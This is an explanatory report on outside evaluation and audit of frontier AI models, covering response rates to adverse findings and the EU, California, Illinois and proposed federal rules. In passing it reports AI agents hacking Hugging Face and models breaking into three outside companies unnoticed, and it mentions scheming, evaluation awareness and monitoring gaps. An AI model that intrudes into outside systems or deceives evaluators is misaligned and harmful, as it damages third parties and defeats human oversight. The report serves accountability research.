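Results from outside groups need the same checks as a developer's own. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then corrected it to about 12 in March 2026 after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The error was small compared with the estimate's uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, but many readers remember only the headline number. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Mistakes like these make a model look more dangerous than it is, and a developer would be right to complain about them.

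Some disputes are about assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code does only four times as much work. Kwa said that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

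Outside experts can also underestimate a risk. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's figure of at least 1.5 was closer to what METR later found. After reading her METR colleagues' assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, a stronger conclusion than the one in METR's official review. When colleagues disagree, a group should publish the range of views alongside its main estimate, as METR did when it disclosed that its team was not unanimous.

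## Getting developers and governments to respond

A finding can be accurate, public and widely read without changing anything. In November 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which reported an attempt to count how often AI companies and governments act on what outsiders find.

### How often developers respond in public

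Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they rested on test evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. This standard is fair because companies can't easily dismiss a kind of hazard they have publicly said they watch for. Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

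For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly credited the finding. Policymakers did not do much better. They took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

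The study counts a company as not having responded if it fixes a flaw privately or announces a fix without saying who found the flaw, so the 86% is not the share of warnings that developers ignored. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as unanswered, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the published figure would be the same. Some companies may have good security reasons to say little. Developers also had at most three months to answer the newest findings before the study came out.

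The definition can also be too broad, because a company may credit an outsider for a change it was about to make anyway, and a documented fix may not work.

The sample also limits what the study shows about independent groups. Academics often test public models without contacting the developer, which probably makes a response less likely. Government institutes often test models before release, when developers can fix problems without announcing them. The 86% figure combines these evaluations with those of groups like METR and Apollo, so it isn't the response rate for any one kind of evaluator. The study also leaves out confidential findings. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI gave Google a private report after its secure-enclave pilot. If Google changed its model as a result, neither the finding nor the change would appear in a study of public evidence.

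Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues that argued for wider access, and so is not a neutral observer. Whether a response is "proportionate" is also partly a matter of judgement. But the study's fairly modest conclusion is that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This would be a problem even if developers had fixed every flaw, because outsiders could not distinguish them from companies that had fixed none.

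### Changes that followed an outside finding

Outside findings have led to changes in some documented cases. The clearest case, though one of the smallest, is Anthropic's fix for the monitoring bug that METR found. The fix followed within a day and addressed the fault METR had reported, so it is hard to think of another cause. But the case would not meet the Belfer definition if only METR had described it publicly, because that definition requires the company's own account.

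After METR asked for details in 2025, Anthropic also corrected what it had said about training pressure on its model's chain of thought. This is good evidence that METR's question caused the correction, although it changed a document and not a model.

The cause of OpenAI's changes is less certain. The company extended its monitoring of training after METR and Redwood found gaps in its internal monitoring, but its agents hacked Hugging Face that same summer, which was sufficient reason for the change. OpenAI's late revision of the GPT-6 Astra system card matched Apollo's concerns about evaluation awareness, but this is weaker evidence of Apollo's influence than an explicit credit would be.

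A disclosure can also prompt changes at companies it isn't about. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts how Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. That disclosure came from a developer, but an evaluator that finds a new kind of failure at one company could help in the same way by warning the others, if its contract allows.

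No company in these cases held back a model because of an outside result. The cases mostly concern monitoring and documents, which a company can change without losing sales. A funder should therefore ask an evaluator what the company changed, as well as whether it changed anything, because quick repairs don't show that the evaluator could influence a release.

Anthropic and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. But companies can drop voluntary commitments. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

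Evaluators could make responses easier to trace by borrowing a procedure that *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes for licensed verifiers. After an adverse finding, the company records what it did and why, and sends the record to the verifier and the body that oversees the verifier. The verifier then retests the system where people use it and checks whether the fix has caused related problems. Retesting matters because a company could block the exact prompts in a report without fixing the underlying weakness.

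A private group cannot impose this procedure, but it can ask for parts of it in its contract. The company could agree to reply in writing by a set date, and the group could publish the reply beside its recommendations and say whether it had retested the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also describes public recommendations and developer responses as a form of accountability. It favours detailed reports over summaries, partly because they let readers judge whether the company's proposed action is adequate.

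### What the EU and California require

Laws can require a developer to give outside evaluators access, to act on their findings, or to publish those findings. Most existing laws do much more to require publication than to require action.

The EU's Code of Practice has the most direct provisions on outside testing of models. Companies that sign it commit to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary and the company chooses its evaluators, so a group like METR cannot use the Code to demand access. Signatories publish summaries of their safety documents only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

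The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it (Article 92), and it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model (Article 93). If a developer ignores an outside group's findings, the group may do better to take them to the EU's AI Office, which can recommend using these powers.

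California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the law as a way to generate the evidence policymakers need for later decisions, since acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and gives government bodies some power to check their claims.

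Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can simply say so. The law gives outside groups no right to test a model and does not require companies to respond to their findings. California and New York both dropped an audit requirement that advocates wanted from their laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Ziosi and colleagues, who broadly support SB 53, accept that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

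### Illinois's audits

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later. The details below come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. LegiScan's summary of the final bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists the same main elements.

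The audit duty covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's safety requirements. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and take no copies.

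In the report, the auditor has to describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls, explain how the audit was done and disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it has to describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal as far as it safely can. The law is stricter here than METR's four-company pilot, which did not mark every redaction. But the company makes the redactions itself, and the version it has to send to the attorney general is also redacted.

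The law gives the auditor a strong right of access and the public something to read, but it does not require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. But a company could obey the law while running a risky model. Each company writes its own framework and can change it later if it publishes a justification, so an audit might confirm that a company has followed weak rules.

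Readers could easily mistake such an audit for proof that the company's models are safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Illinois also bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire presumably could not audit Anthropic, but the rule would not stop it from auditing Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The company also chooses its auditor and can hire a more agreeable one the next year. Bak-Coleman finds a similar gap in AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, which cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. As a simple remedy, Brundage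 has suggested that companies being audited "can pay but not select" the auditor.

### The proposed federal law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than any of the state laws. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which showed no further action as of early September.

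The bill has two tiers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outsider each year to audit its compliance. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also face continuing assessments by independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework.

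This is also the closest any of the laws comes to a duty to respond. To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the company had carried it out. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to put bad findings in writing. They might also protect themselves by adding minor recommendations to their reports, which would make the serious ones easier to miss.

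*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, far more than in Illinois. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Officials would still have to write many of the detailed rules, including when a company must take corrective action.

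Two definitions could weaken the bill. It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could defend a large risk by predicting even larger benefits. It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold.

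The table compares what each law would give an outside evaluator.

| Law | Access | Duty to respond to a finding | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | For evaluators whom signatories choose, and experts whom the Commission appoints | Only if the Commission steps in | Summaries of companies' safety documents, where needed |
| California SB 53 | None | None | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments |
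| Illinois SB 315 | For the auditor, from 2028 | None | Also a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | For auditors and licensed verifiers | Corrective action, under rules not yet written | Safety frameworks and transparency reports |

The bill would also override state laws on AI risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. If Congress passed it before 2028, Illinois's audits might never start. The override may be part of the bill's appeal to companies that would rather follow one federal law than several state ones. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

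Rubio-Licht also reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body could probably start work sooner than a federal licensing system, but the companies would have a say in their own tests.

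Freedman and Hadfield want verifiers that are independent of both the companies and any industry-run body. They argue that no independent institution would have discovered that summer's break-ins if the companies had not disclosed them. This argument is strong for Anthropic's incidents, which even Anthropic had missed, but weaker for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and could have told the public. Freedman has a stake in the argument, since Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. Even so, it is hard to defend a system in which the public relies on either the attacker's developer or the victim to speak up.

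### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligence think evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that when leading experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its developers should have to prove it safe before they continue. In their view, evaluators reverse this burden of proof, because companies carry on until someone outside shows that a particular model is dangerous. The campaigners also argue that evaluation can make a difference only under laws that require action, and that it draws people and money away from efforts to pass such laws.

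The Belfer study supports part of this. One binding action in more than three years is very little, and neither California nor Illinois requires a model to pass an outside test before release, so a company can still release a model after a worrying result.

The claim that evaluation holds back regulation is weaker. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, and the law requires auditors with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Some of them are likely to come from groups like these. MultiState notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build that expertise. A law that required proof of safety would need such people even more. This evidence doesn't show what campaigners could have achieved with the same money, which can't be tested.

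Evaluators can also reply that in much of their recent work they do ask companies to make the case for safety. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check developers' own safety claims, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports work in roughly this way.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. METR's October 2026 review found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment, but no law required Anthropic to act on that finding. A drug company whose trials fell that far short would not get permission to sell its drug. The campaigners are right about where the burden lies today, but the fault is mostly in the law. American drug makers did not have to prove that their products worked until 1962, after decades of weaker rules. Regulators could not have enforced that requirement without people who knew how to test drugs.

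### Whether alarming results help developers

Developers may also benefit from frightening results. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that a finding that a model can plan a deception or break into a network is also an advertisement for its capabilities. Developers choose which results to feature in a system card and which evaluators get access, so they can promote the dangers that make their models look impressive. The press also likes dramatic capabilities, and a model that schemed in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that schemed in 50%. Evaluators who need attention or access may therefore spend too much time testing what a model can be made to do and too little measuring how often it does so unprompted.

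Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, and some evidence since then points against Leicht's view. Anthropic kept private the estimate that AI was making its research almost twice as fast, which a company looking for publicity would probably have announced. It also redacted much of the evidence for METR's later estimate, and Meta withheld its results on Llama 4's biological and cyber risks.

Those examples don't disprove the theory, since a company might welcome one kind of alarm and suppress another. If Leicht is right, developers should be happier to publicise high scores on difficult tasks than evidence that their safeguards fail or their agents lie. Researchers could test this by asking outside evaluators which results developers wanted to include in system cards and which to leave out. In the meantime, evaluators can make their findings harder to use as advertising by reporting how often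 a model misbehaves and how much its attack would help a real criminal.

### Warnings without consequences

Leicht also worries that people will get used to doing nothing. If evaluators keep reporting alarming results and companies keep releasing the models without obvious disaster, opponents of regulation can point to the earlier warnings as false alarms. Leicht thinks evaluators should openly call for companies to stop releasing current models if those models are seriously dangerous. If the results matter mainly as signs of what later models may do, Leicht thinks evaluators should say so and drop the dramatic language.

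The Belfer figures show that a lack of visible response is normal. They don't show that attention is falling, which would require evidence that companies respond less often to similar findings than they used to. The events of 2026 suggest that attention can recover quickly. After that summer's break-ins, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and began giving METR staff employee-like access. This is only partly reassuring for evaluators, because companies seem to have reacted much more to real harm than to the earlier warnings. The warnings may still have helped people understand the incidents when they happened, though it is hard to say how much.

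Leicht suggests that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. It should also be clear whether the concern is about the current model or its successors. A neutral body could make the recommendation instead of the evaluators, by combining several groups' results. METR's reviews of Anthropic partly meet this proposal, since they state whether METR agrees with the company's risk rating, but this is not advice on whether to release a model.

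Such advice would carry some risk for a small group. A developer might be slower to invite back an evaluator who had publicly told it not to release a product, and an evaluator who recommended delay too often would lose credibility when nothing went wrong. But the advice would also leave a record that outsiders could check to see which warnings a company had overruled and how often the evaluator had been right.
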